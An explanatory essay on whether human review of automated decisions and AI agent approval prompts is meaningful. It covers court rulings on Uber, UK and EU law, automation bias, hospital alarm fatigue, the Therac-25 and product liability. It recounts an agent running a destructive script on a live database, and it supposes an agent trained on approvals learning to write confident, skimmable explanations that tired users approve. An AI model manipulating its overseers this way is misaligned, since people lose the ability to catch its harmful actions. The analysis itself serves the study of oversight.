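The appeal court did not accept that Uber's review involved real human intervention for three of the four drivers. Uber hadn't explained how its employees influenced the outcome, and there was no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or heard their side. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the team worked in Cracow, and the court had no examples or figures for cases in which it spoke to a blocked driver before deciding whether to make the block permanent. The judges concluded that Uber hadn't shown the review to be much more than "a purely symbolic act". The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had held a personal interview before closing the account, which made real human involvement plausible.

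The two courts disagreed mainly about what proof to require. The lower court accepted a written procedure and two signatures, while the appeal court wanted evidence that somebody had carried out the review. An interview isn't conclusive either, since the interviewer may already have decided, but it can give a reviewer information that the software never had.

The appeal court also ordered Uber and Ola to explain much of how their algorithms worked, including how they calculated fraud scores. Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, reports that Uber received a €584,000 penalty in October 2023 for failing to comply. But the court limited the right to an explanation to fully automated decisions. Metikoš criticises this limit because an algorithm can play a crucial part even when a person makes the final decision. The limit also gives companies a reason to provide just enough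 human review to avoid explaining anything.

A much larger penalty followed in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software had suspended drivers suspected of fraud, and suspended or permanently removed drivers with low ratings, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator that received the drivers' complaint, describes a "complete absence of human intervention", so this case isn't about token reviewers. Uber has appealed. It called the fine disproportionate and said that people are now involved in such decisions (Biçer, 2026, *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions*). If anyone challenges those newer decisions, the questions from the 2023 case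 will come up again.

### The British test

Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test has to consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone). Ministers can make regulations about what kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

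The same Act relaxed the ban itself. UK organisations may now make most kinds of significant decision automatically if they tell the people affected, let them respond to and challenge the decision, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records. So having only a token reviewer no longer makes most automated decisions unlawful, but it doesn't exempt a company from providing these safeguards.

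Under the UK regulator's guidance on AI, which predates the Act, reviewers should weigh up and interpret the software's recommendation, consider all the available input data and take other factors into account. They also need the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. A reviewer who thinks hard about a score but never opens the file behind it would not meet this standard.

### What the AI Act expects of overseers

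The GDPR applies when a company makes a decision about someone, while the EU's AI Act applies earlier, when the system is designed. Under Article 14, the makers of high-risk AI systems must build them so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include selecting job applicants and assessing whether someone should get credit.

Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for signs that it is going wrong, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to ignore or reverse that output and stop the system safely. The article specifically requires that they be able to remain aware of automation bias, which is the tendency to accept an automated system's output with too little checking.

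Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems, which the Act calls deployers, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. So even with a well-designed system, a company can't assign oversight to whoever is available.

The Act goes further for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have *separately* verified it. This is stricter than requiring two employees to agree, since the second may just copy the first.

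These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as recruitment and credit, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July delayed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), they will now start on 2 December 2027 for those uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

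Even when the duties apply, a maker could perhaps comply with the part about automation bias by adding a paragraph to the manual. That would probably change little, because developers who know about incidents with agents don't seem to review approvals more carefully.

### Why reviewers agree with machines

Unlike habituation, automation bias can affect someone's first decision. A person may read a recommendation carefully and still accept it because a computer produced it. This may be one reason Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

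In his influential paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green compared what 41 policies ask of the people overseeing government algorithms with research on what people can do. He concluded that people generally can't do the job because they are bad at judging the quality of an algorithm's advice and at deciding when to override it. Giving them more freedom to disagree therefore doesn't reliably improve the results.

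Green also argues that these policies can do harm, because the promise of human oversight makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable and gives its maker and the agency someone else to blame (the "moral crumple zone" problem). He proposes that agencies produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and then submit their case to public review, before they adopt the algorithm.

He studied government algorithms, many of which make predictions about people, so his findings don't prove that users can't check an agent's commands. Checking whether a command deletes a folder is easier than checking whether a defendant will reoffend, because the user can find the answer before deciding. But his demand for evidence also applies to agents. A maker that calls its approval prompt a safeguard should be able to show that people catch bad actions with it.

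Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend the criticism to agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper that draws on earlier research and reports no new experiment. They argue that overseeing an agent gradually weakens the abilities that oversight requires. Users have to pursue their own goals while also approving actions, checking accuracy and anticipating side effects, and the agent produces material faster than anyone can review it. People also agree more readily with a suggestion they see before forming their own view, an effect called anchoring. Approval prompts encourage anchoring because the agent always proposes an action first.

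The longer-term problem is loss of skill. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation", in which people who leave routine work to a machine lose the practice they need when the machine fails. A programmer who stops writing database scripts may become worse at spotting a dangerous one. Ines never had that skill, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that beginners who rely on agents may never acquire it.

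They also describe a possible feedback loop, though they don't show that it has happened. If a company treats approvals as a sign of success and trains its agent on them, the agent may learn to write confident, easily skimmed explanations that tired people approve.

The evidence for lasting damage is weaker than the evidence for automation bias. It includes developers' own accounts and a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model, a very different task from approving commands. People may also adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people using a search engine evaluate what it returns, whereas people using an agent are expected to authorise an action. That difference makes mistakes more serious, but it doesn't show that people can't learn.

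### Five working criteria

None of these laws or rulings contains a complete checklist, but between them they suggest five criteria for meaningful review.

The reviewer must have the authority to change the outcome in practice as well as on paper. An employee who has to justify every reversal to an annoyed manager has less authority than their formal role gives them.

**Competence.** The reviewer must know enough about both the subject and the system to recognise a mistake.

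**Information.** The reviewer needs the relevant facts, and not just the software's conclusion. Uber's interview with the fourth driver mattered partly for this reason.

To consider all the relevant data, a reviewer needs enough time to read it, though no law specifies a number of minutes. A reviewer who handles 400 cases in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. If a file takes ten minutes to read, the review can't be meaningful, however conscientious the reviewer is.

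Evidence of human oversight has to include a record of whether reviewers were right when they overruled the software. Uber's case suffered because it had no examples or figures to show that its team's review made a difference. The number of reversals isn't enough, because a reviewer can reverse decisions without checking whether the software was wrong. Suppose software flags 1,000 drivers for fraud and is wrong about 50 of them. A reviewer who clears 50 drivers at random to look independent will correct only two or three of those mistakes on average.

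Mitchell and colleagues suggest warning signs that review is failing. Reviewers may spend less time on each case while approving just as many, spend no longer on complicated cases than on simple ones, or stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. An organisation can also plant known errors and count how many the reviewers catch. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may start trying to score well on the measure instead of reviewing well.

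The table applies the five criteria to the click that emptied Ines's database.

| Criterion | Did Ines's review meet it? |
|---|---|
| Authority | Yes, because "No" would have stopped the command |
| Competence | Doubtful, because she could judge simple commands but perhaps not the script |
| Information | No, because the prompt didn't show that the database was live |
| Time | Yes for a single prompt, but less clearly for sixty-one in an afternoon |
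| Record of real disagreement | No, though the first sixty commands gave her nothing to object to |

Approval prompts meet the authority criterion best, and it is also the easiest one for a developer to meet because it requires only a working "No" button.

### Reviewing for oneself

A sign-off that fails these criteria doesn't give Ines a claim under the laws they come from. Article 22 protects people from decisions about them, and her agent wasn't evaluating her. A tool that repairs software tests for a bicycle workshop isn't a high-risk system under the AI Act, and someone who uses an agent purely for personal purposes doesn't count as a deployer under that Act.

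The difference is justified because the law has less reason to insist on careful review when the reviewer's own property is at stake. An Uber driver can't choose who reviews the fraud report and loses an income if the reviewer is careless, whereas Ines is checking work on her own system and is entitled to decide that skimming is good enough. But the law has more reason to require careful review if she has been led to think she is checking something she can't see.

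Ines's incentives are also mixed. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the person overseeing an agent should not benefit from having its output approved. Users nearly always do benefit, because they want the job finished. But unlike an employee in Cracow, Ines bears the losses from her own mistakes, which gives her a reason to look closely. Her wish to finish is probably the stronger influence, since she feels it at every prompt and losses are rare.

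The laws apply much more directly when a user approves a decision about someone else. Suppose the workshop advertises for a mechanic and receives 40 applications. Ines's agent reads them, picks three people to interview and asks, "Send rejection emails to the other 37 applicants?" If she clicks "Yes" without opening any of the applications, a court could well treat the rejections as fully automated, and her business would have to answer for them under Article 22. Reading the agent's one-line reasons might not be enough, because a reviewer should consider all the relevant data. Spending five minutes on each of the 37 applications would take her about three hours, much of the time she hoped to save.

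From December 2027 she could also have duties under the AI Act, because recruitment is a high-risk use. As the deployer, she would have to assign a competent person to oversee the agent, and in such a small workshop the only candidate may be Ines. If the agent's maker never intended it for recruitment, she might also take on the maker's duties under the Act, including designing the system so that somebody can oversee it.

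## Who is held responsible when hospital staff stop responding to alarms?

Ines oversees her agent alone, but hospital staff miss alarms even with a team of nurses on the ward and engineers, managers and insurers behind them. This is usually called alarm fatigue, or alert fatigue when doctors click past warnings in prescribing software. Hospitals had both problems long before anyone used AI agents, so there is some record of who was held responsible for the mistakes and what changed afterwards.

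### An alarm every eight minutes

Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five intensive care units at a San Francisco hospital for 31 days (*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, 2014). The monitors, which track measurements such as heart rhythm and blood pressure, produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, which is 187 per bed per day, or roughly one every eight minutes.

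Four nurse researchers then compared 12,671 alarms about abnormal heart rhythms with the recorded heart traces and found that 88.8% were false. A patient can set off a false alarm by brushing their teeth. Many true alarms needed no response. Of the 168 alarms that correctly detected ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, only about 12 were for episodes long enough to need treatment. The researchers checked only six kinds of alarm, so the 88.8% figure doesn't apply to all two and a half million.

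The hospital's own settings caused some of the noise. The manufacturer had set the monitors to report atrial fibrillation, a common irregular rhythm, as silent text, and the hospital had changed this to a beep. Some patients have the condition continuously, and Drew and colleagues recommend an alarm only when it starts or stops.

According to the review *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, responding to alarms takes up 35% of an intensive care nurse's working time. At that rate, a nurse who investigated every alarm more thoroughly would have to neglect other work.

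### Alerts that doctors override

An alert in prescribing software is closer to an approval prompt, because the doctor decides whether to go ahead and the software records the decision. Ridgely and Greenberg (2012), in *Too Many Alerts, Too Much Liability*, cite a 2007 review in which doctors went ahead with 88% of orders that triggered an alert. More recent figures are similar. Between 2019 and 2021, doctors at one large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about "very severe" drug interactions, according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*. Alanazi, alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of drug interaction alerts in 2020.

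Most of these overrides may have been correct. When pharmacists at the teaching hospital reviewed overrides, they recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates in primary care practices linked to two Harvard hospitals. Reviewers judged 68.2% of a sample of 496 overrides to be appropriate. The other 158 included overrides for drug combinations that could damage the heart or sharply lower blood pressure.

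A low response rate to alarms could reflect good judgement or carelessness, as could a high approval rate for agent prompts. Hospitals can at least check the patient's records afterwards to tell which it was.

### Quieter wards

Hospitals can reduce the number of alarms. *Sorting Sounds* (America's Essential Hospitals, 2014) reports that Boston Medical Center sharply cut its clinically insignificant alarms, partly by adjusting its equipment, and that nurses and patients were more satisfied.

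It is harder to show that patients are safer. Deaths from missed alarms are rare on any one ward, so a hospital might need many years of data to detect a decrease. Removing alarms can also remove one that would have mattered. Satisfaction and noise levels don't measure safety, and the case for quieter wards still relies heavily on the expectation that staff will respond better to the remaining alarms.

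Prescribing alerts offer some indirect support for that expectation. The Harvard-linked practices had screened out many unimportant alerts, and their doctors accepted 40% of the rest, compared with roughly 10% at the other two hospitals. But the practices also differed from those hospitals in their patients and software, and accepting an alert doesn't always prevent an injury.

Sometimes a small change could remove many alerts. At the teaching hospital, one combination of two types of blood thinner caused 49.8% of the "very severe" alerts. Correcting the rule that flags it might do more to preserve doctors' attention than training would.

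### Alarm load becomes a management problem

In *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013), the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, counted 98 alarm-related incidents reported over three and a half years, 80 of them fatal. Most of this reporting is voluntary, so the figures don't show how common such deaths are. Alarm fatigue was the most common contributing factor. In 36 incidents, someone had inappropriately turned an alarm off, much as some agent users turn off permission prompts.

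The alert recommended training staff, but its first recommendations were for the hospital's leaders, who were to list the devices with alarms in high-risk areas, choose suitable default settings for each area, and identify alarms that weren't clinically necessary.

This approach then became part of accreditation. According to Healthcare Facilities Today's *Joint Commission 2014 National Patient Safety Goals released*, hospitals had to make alarm safety a priority from January 2014, and a second phase on managing alarms was to follow in January 2016. The Joint Commission has since replaced its National Patient Safety Goals with a new set, in force from January 2026. OR Manager's *Joint Commission releases National Performance Goal briefs* (2025) notes that the change added no new requirements.

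The Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025) still includes the alarm goal, with two requirements. A hospital must identify its most important alarms, considering whether each one is needed or only adds to alarm fatigue. It must also have written policies on when staff may disable an alarm and who has the authority to change its settings or switch it off. The hospital must therefore manage excess alarms whether or not any nurse has made a mistake.

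### The nurse, the employer and the hospital

In the United States, an injured patient can sue the clinician for negligence. The patient must prove that the clinician owed a duty of care, fell short of what a reasonably careful clinician would have done, and thereby caused harm.

Ridgely and Greenberg explain how prescribing software can make a doctor's legal position worse. A doctor who follows bad advice from the software can't use it as an excuse, because courts expect doctors to use their own judgement. And if the doctor ignores good advice that appears among hundreds of useless alerts, the software's records will show it.

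The patient can often sue the hospital as well. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for an employee's negligence at work even if the employer did nothing wrong. Many American doctors are independent contractors, which can protect the hospital, but courts have sometimes held the hospital liable anyway because it imposed workplace rules on the doctors.

A hospital also has duties of its own. A Pennsylvania case, *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), lists four: keeping facilities and equipment safe and adequate, choosing competent doctors, overseeing everyone who provides care, and having adequate rules to ensure the quality of that care. To win on these grounds, a patient must show that the hospital knew or should have known about the flaw that caused the injury. Accreditation rules have addressed alarm fatigue for more than a decade, so few hospitals could plausibly claim not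 to have known about it.

The hospital's own duties matter most when everyone on a ward has stopped noticing alarms. A nurse could argue that any reasonable colleague would also have missed the alarm. This might defeat the claim against her, and a vicarious liability claim against the hospital would then fail too, because it requires a negligent employee. The hospital could still be at fault for running a ward where attentive staff miss alarms. The nurse's argument may fail, since a minority of American states allow courts to find a doctor negligent for following a practice the whole profession shares.

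### Ten nurses who heard nothing

In January 2010, an 89-year-old man was recovering from surgery at Massachusetts General Hospital and waiting for a permanent pacemaker. His heart slowed over about 20 minutes and then stopped. *Alarm Fatigue Lawsuit Over Cardiac Monitor Settled* (Kowalczyk, 2011) reports that ten nurses on duty couldn't recall hearing the beeps at the nurses' station or seeing the messages on three hallway signs.

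The hospital published its own investigation as *Did you hear an alarm?* (Bryan, Hopkins and Holden, 2012). Someone had switched off the loudest alarm, which signals a lethal heart rhythm, and the hospital never found out who or when. Staff hadn't known the alarm could be switched off, because the monitoring system was only eight months old and their training had gaps. The screens displayed a message that the alarm was off, but nobody noticed it. The alarm for a slow heartbeat did sound, but it made the same two beeps as an earlier warning about low oxygen.

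Bryan and colleagues list seven causes, only one of which is desensitised staff. Most of the others concern how the hospital installed and configured its monitors and trained people to use them.

The malpractice insurer for Harvard's teaching hospitals settled with the family for $850,000 on behalf of the hospital and the doctors and nurses involved. Because the case never went to trial, no court divided the blame among them. The hospital had apologised in writing, and the family's lawyer said it had recognised its error.

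Afterwards, the hospital disabled the off switch on 1,100 monitors, added speakers and changed some default settings to reduce nuisance alarms. It also ran a campaign with the slogan "Every Alarm Warrants Action", which is hard to reconcile with the Joint Commission's estimate that 85% to 99% of alarms need no clinical intervention. The changes to the defaults are more likely to last, because they don't require nurses to believe a slogan that conflicts with what they see on every shift.

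In a later case, the Boston Globe (2023) reports, Boston Children's Hospital paid $15 million to the parents of a baby who went without oxygen for more than 20 minutes during a test. Their lawyer said staff had failed to monitor the baby properly and focused on what they took to be an equipment malfunction. Suspecting the equipment is a different failure from not hearing an alarm, although frequent false alarms could encourage it. The larger sum doesn't show that this hospital was more to blame, because compensation depends heavily on what the family has lost.

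Individual doctors can be held responsible for a death that leads to changes in how hospitals operate. Ridgely and Greenberg describe the case of Libby Zion, who died in New York in the 1980s after an alleged drug interaction. At trial, her doctors were found negligent and the hospital was cleared, but the controversy led to closer supervision of trainee doctors and limits on their working hours across the country.

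### Why vendors keep too many alerts

Drug-interaction alerts come from software vendors and from the companies that compile lists of interactions for them. Ridgely and Greenberg argue that these companies include too many interactions, listing almost everything because their lawyers warn that an omission could lead to a lawsuit. Ross Koppel, who studied medication errors, joked to American Medical News (2009) that liability lawyers seemed to have written the systems. Some of the companies also use contracts to stop hospitals from changing how severe an alert is and to make hospitals bear the cost of claims.

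An invented example shows why a vendor might keep unnecessary alerts. A system shows doctors 1,000 alerts a year, 100 of them for drug combinations that would injure the patient. Doctors heed one alert in ten, so 90 patients are injured. The vendor then shortens the list to 150 alerts but mistakenly removes ten of the important ones. Doctors now heed 60% of the alerts, so 36 patients are injured after an ignored alert and ten with no alert, for a total of 46. The shorter list prevents 44 injuries, but it also creates ten cases in which a lawyer can point to a missing warning. With the longer list, every injured patient's record showed that a doctor had overridden an alert.

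Ridgely and Greenberg doubt that over-warning protects vendors, because a patient could argue that so many alerts make the product defective. Their search of one national database of verdicts and settlements found at most eight malpractice claims about drug interactions, compared with more than 10,000 results for malpractice in general. This suggests that vendors' fear of lawsuits is exaggerated, though vendors might reply that nobody sues them because their lists of warnings are so long.

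The two authors assess five remedies:

- Professional associations could agree on a list of clinically significant interactions, which courts would probably come to treat as evidence of good practice.
- The Food and Drug Administration could review the software as a high-risk medical device, which would block many claims under state law but cost vendors time and money.
- The government could require the list in the rules under which it paid hospitals and doctors to adopt electronic records.
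- It could instead make the list part of the certification standard for the records software.
- Congress could create a "safe harbor", so that nobody could use a doctor's choice of the shorter list as evidence of negligence.

They favour a combination built around an agreed, officially endorsed list. They are less convinced by the safe harbor because they found no evidence that a shorter list would increase anyone's legal risk. Any fixed list is also limited because it wouldn't supply facts about the individual patient, such as heart measurements. Many false alerts at the teaching hospital arose because the software ignored such facts.

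### No hospital behind the user

The maker of an AI agent has some of the same reasons to over-warn. If it removes a prompt and the agent then does damage, people can easily point to the missing prompt. If it keeps the prompt, the log may show that the user approved. But frequent prompts also make an agent less attractive to the people choosing one, whereas doctors have to use the prescribing software their hospital buys. Anthropic's decision to make automated review the default suggests that the wish for fewer interruptions can outweigh the reasons to over-warn.

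Another difference is expertise. American law lets drug makers meet their duty to warn patients by warning the prescribing doctor, who has the training to weigh the risk. Ridgely and Greenberg think vendors of prescribing software would probably have similar protection. That reasoning doesn't apply to Ines, because she isn't a programmer and has no specialist between her and the agent.

The comparison with hospitals works best for a company whose programmers use agents at work. Such a company could follow the Joint Commission's approach by deciding which prompts matter, dropping the rest, and limiting who can turn prompts off. It has a reason to manage prompts this way because it would usually have to compensate outsiders harmed by its employees' negligence.

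When the nurses in Boston missed the alarm, an insurer paid, engineers examined the logs, and managers changed every monitor in the building. Nobody trained Ines to read commands, and nobody takes over for her after sixty prompts. She bears the loss of her own work unless she has suitable insurance, and her customers will complain to her. She is responsible to them as a hospital is to its patients, but she also does the nurse's job of responding to each alert. The agent's maker can see approval rates across all its users and change the defaults for everyone, much as hospital managers can, but it isn't her employer.

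## Can the design of an approval prompt be negligent?

The maker of Ines's agent chose what her prompt displayed, how often prompts appeared and what a single "Yes" could set off. Although it isn't her employer, it can be legally responsible for those choices if they were careless or made its product defective. Courts have little experience with approval prompts, but they could borrow from the standards that engineers of dangerous machines have long had for the mistakes users predictably make.

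### Mistakes that makers should expect

IEC 62366-1, an international standard on the usability of medical devices, calls these mistakes use errors. A use error is something a user does, or fails to do, that leads to a different result than the maker intended or the user expected. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy on medical devices, explains that the standard avoids the term "user error" because the aim is to reduce mistakes caused by poor usability without blaming the user.

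The IEC's standard (2015) counts use errors as part of normal use, so a manufacturer following it has to assess and reduce the risks of those errors, but not the risks of abnormal use. The FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) reserves the term "abnormal use" for deliberate acts, such as sabotage or reckless use, that no reasonable interface could prevent.

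If the maker expected Ines to check each command, her click was a use error. Switching off every prompt on a live system looks more like abnormal use, but so many people use bypass mode that a maker could hardly call it unforeseeable. The Johner Institute quotes ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, as stating that foreseeable misuse can result from "readily predictable human behaviour", whether or not the user meant to misuse the product. The FDA also lists "inappropriate user habits" among the hazards that a manufacturer may have anticipated and failed to reduce.

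These documents cover medical devices, and the FDA's guidance isn't binding even there, so the maker of a programming agent breaks no rule by ignoring them. They would still be useful evidence of what careful manufacturers do when a mistake could cause serious harm.

### Design first, warnings last

ISO 14971 ranks the ways to control a risk. The best is to design the hazard out, for example with a connector that doesn't fit the wrong socket. The next best is to add protective measures such as guards and interlocks (mechanisms that block a dangerous step until conditions are safe). Information, such as a caution in the manual or a training course, comes last because people forget it or don't have it to hand.

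Designing out the hazard could mean giving Ines's agent no access to the live database. A protective measure could be an automatic backup before any script runs. Advice in the manual to read commands carefully would count as information.

An approval prompt is harder to classify. The FDA lists warning screens among protective measures, and the pause before a command runs works somewhat like an interlock. But unlike an interlock, which works even when nobody is paying attention, the pause protects Ines only if she reads and understands the prompt. The FDA also recommends automating tasks that people tend to get wrong, and checking sixty commands in a row fits that description.

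Whatever measure a manufacturer chooses, the FDA expects it to test the finished device on people who represent its real users. Each distinct group needs at least 15 participants, and professionals and laypeople count as separate groups. The company's employees shouldn't take part, except in rare cases. Conditions have to be realistic, and if people normally repeat a task, participants should repeat it in the test. The results should show no mistakes that could cause serious harm and that a better design could reduce.

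A maker can expose a common problem with an approval prompt by testing it on 15 people. If one user in five would approve a dangerous command, a test of that size has about a 96% chance of including at least one who does. In Anthropic's experiment, 86% of testers approved the dangerous command, so a group of 15 would typically include about 13 who did. A maker that tested only the first prompt of a session would miss the effect of habituation, and one that recruited only programmers would learn little about how someone like Ines responds.

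### The machine with a "proceed" key

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six people massive overdoses, some of them fatal. The standard account is *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993).

When the machine detected a fault it classed as minor, it paused, and the operator could press "P" for "proceed" up to five times before the machine required a full reset. According to *The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to the article, some error messages consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual didn't explain. On some days, one clinic had about 40 malfunctions of a single kind. An operator involved in an overdose testified that she had become insensitive to malfunctions, and that her instructors had mentioned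 "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

In July 1985, a Therac-25 radiation therapy machine at a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, stopped after five seconds and displayed a message that it had delivered no dose. The operator pressed "P" to proceed, got the same result, and kept trying until the machine locked after the fifth pause. A technician from AECL, the manufacturer, later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads. A typical single treatment is about 200 rads.

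Canada's radiation regulator then asked AECL to make the machine stop completely after this kind of fault, which would have removed the option of pressing "P". AECL only reduced the number of retries from five to three. In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, saw "Malfunction 54" and a reading that suggested her patient had received far too little radiation, so she pressed "P". But he had just received a massive overdose. The machine fired again as he was getting up to find help, and he died five months later.

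Habituation explains only part of this. The first burst of radiation at Tyler came before any message appeared. Three weeks later, the same operator saw the same message with another patient and ran into the treatment room, but that patient also died. Leveson and Turner call the interface "really a side issue" and put more weight on AECL's decision to rely on software for safety. The older Therac-20 contained the same software error, but its separate protective circuits kept the beam off, so the error only blew fuses.

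The messages also lacked information that operators needed. At Tyler, the radiation had overwhelmed the sensors, so even an attentive operator would have concluded that the dose was too low. Reading more carefully wouldn't have helped Ines either.

*The Therac-25* (Leveson, 2017) argues that it is unrealistic to rely on operators to catch errors, particularly without giving them the means to do so. It also recommends making safe states easy to reach and unsafe states hard to reach. By that standard, an agent is badly designed if it asks for the same keystroke to approve creating a folder and emptying a database.

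### What would a careful company spend?

Like a claim against a clinician, a negligence claim over a design depends largely on whether the maker took reasonable care. American courts often explain reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose from its moorings in New York harbour. Judge Learned Hand suggested that a precaution is required when

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm and *L* is the size of the loss. Juries don't usually do the arithmetic, but it helps in comparing designs.

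Suppose users run a million commands, one in 10,000 is dangerous, and each dangerous command that runs costs 2,000 euros. Users spend five seconds on each prompt, and their time is worth 30 euros an hour. Automated review costs one cent per command and wrongly blocks 0.4% of commands, and each wrongful block costs the user one euro in time. All these figures are invented except the 0.4%. The catch rates were measured in Anthropic's experiment: 13.6% for people, 89% for the reviewing model and just under 90% for both together.

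| Check | Remaining losses (euros) | Cost of checking (euros) | Total (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200,000 | 0 | 200,000 |
| Approval prompts | 172,800 | 41,700 | 214,500 |
| Automated review | 22,000 | 14,000 | 36,000 |
| Both | 20,900 | 55,700 | 76,600 |

On these figures, a maker that relies on prompts alone looks careless, because adding automated review would prevent about 152,000 euros of losses for 14,000 euros. This conclusion would barely hold if dangerous commands were ten times rarer. Prompts also appear to cost more than they save, but that result reverses if users spend three seconds on each prompt instead of five.

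The calculation leaves out the cost of building the reviewing model. If that cost were 500,000 euros, a maker would recover it after about 3.6 million commands. A large company would reach that number quickly, but a volunteer with a few hundred users might never reach it, so a court could reasonably expect less of the volunteer.

Hand's formula counts everyone's losses, including those of Ines's customers, which she could ignore when deciding whether to read a prompt. The bigger weakness is that the catch rates come from clearly dangerous commands, and the command Ines approved wasn't clearly dangerous. Her best argument would therefore be that the maker failed to take some other precaution.

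### A safer design that would have helped

American product liability law applies much the same test. Under the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement, which many state courts follow, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. Some states use a different test, either instead or in addition, which is whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect.

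Ines would have to identify a specific alternative and show that it would probably have prevented or reduced her loss. A sandbox without network access is a strong candidate if the live database was on another machine. OpenAI already ships one, so the maker couldn't easily claim it was impractical. An automatic backup would have let her restore the data regardless of what the agent had misunderstood, although copying a very large database before every script might be too slow. The agent could also have checked which database the script would reach and described that database correctly in the prompt.

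The maker might reply that the prompt was a warning and that the user ignored it. Under an influential rule from 1965, a seller could assume that users would read and follow a warning. Under the stricter 1998 restatement, a maker that can reasonably design out a risk can't leave a significant part of it in place and rely on a warning.

The Texas Supreme Court adopted the stricter view in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998). A 16-inch tyre exploded and injured a mechanic who was fitting it to a 16.5-inch rim. A prominent label on the tyre warned against combining those sizes. The court still upheld the finding that the tyre was defective, because a safer design was available. The jury could consider the label, but the label didn't rule out a defect.

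Ines's case is stronger than the mechanic's in this respect, because her prompt didn't warn her about the live database. But if she sued over the missing warning, she would also face the question of whether she would have heeded it. The maker could cite its own evidence that most people approve dangerous commands anyway. In a claim over the design, the same evidence would hurt the maker by showing that a prompt is a poor safeguard. Her lawyers would therefore probably do better to argue that the maker should have provided a backup or a sandbox than that it should have written a clearer prompt.

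### Is an agent a product?

These product rules apply only if an agent is a product. American law traditionally reserves the term for physical goods and excludes services and ideas. In 1991, for example, the Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book about mushrooms weren't a product, after two readers relied on it and became seriously ill.

In 2023, judges in two groups of lawsuits claiming that social media had harmed young people disagreed about how product liability law applies to apps. A state judge in Los Angeles rejected the product liability claims but allowed a negligence claim to continue. A federal judge in northern California considered whether individual features, such as parental controls, resembled parts of a product, and refused to classify apps as a whole.

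A federal judge in Florida took a similar approach to AI in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). A mother had sued after her teenage son, who had spent months talking to a chatbot, killed himself. The judge allowed product liability claims about defects in the app's design, but not claims about the ideas or expressions in it. The ruling came before any evidence had been tested at trial, and the parties later agreed to settle.

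If other courts follow that distinction, a claim about an agent that has no backup or runs outside a sandbox should qualify as a product liability claim, because it concerns how the software works. A complaint about the words "Prepare the test data" might be harder to classify. Ines could also sue for negligence, which doesn't require the agent to be a product.

A California law approved in October 2025 stops those who develop, modify or use an AI system from defending themselves merely by arguing that it acted autonomously (Yao, 2026, *Acting with AI*). The maker of Ines's agent couldn't escape liability there just because the model generated the command.

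### Evidence from the maker's own figures

If a user sued Anthropic over a prompt like Ines's, the user's lawyers would cite the company's own figures on how people respond to prompts.

The figures would be strong evidence that the company could foresee careless approvals. It doesn't matter much that nobody could have predicted this particular script. Yao describes the legal scholar Anat Lior's argument that courts can assess foreseeability at a general level, so a kind of AI failure may be foreseeable even when a specific instance isn't. Yao accepts this as a reason to impose a duty of care, but thinks it doesn't settle how to divide fault.

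However, a company that foresees harm is negligent only if it also failed to take a reasonable precaution. Carmakers know almost exactly how many people will die on the roads next year, and that knowledge alone doesn't make them negligent. Anthropic could point out that it responded to its findings by making automated review the default in most of its interactive products.

That change could become evidence, depending on when the injury happened. In American federal courts, a claimant generally can't use a safety improvement made after her injury to prove that the earlier design was negligent or defective, since companies might otherwise hesitate to make improvements. She can use it to show that the improvement was feasible if the company disputes that. The rule doesn't protect a company that already had the safer design when she was injured.

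Using a company's research against it could discourage it from studying its users. But a company that never measured its users' behaviour can still be negligent, because negligence also covers what a company *should* have known. After decades of research on security warnings, and once one maker has published figures on its own users, another maker would struggle to claim that it didn't expect approval fatigue.

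### Liability without negligence in Europe

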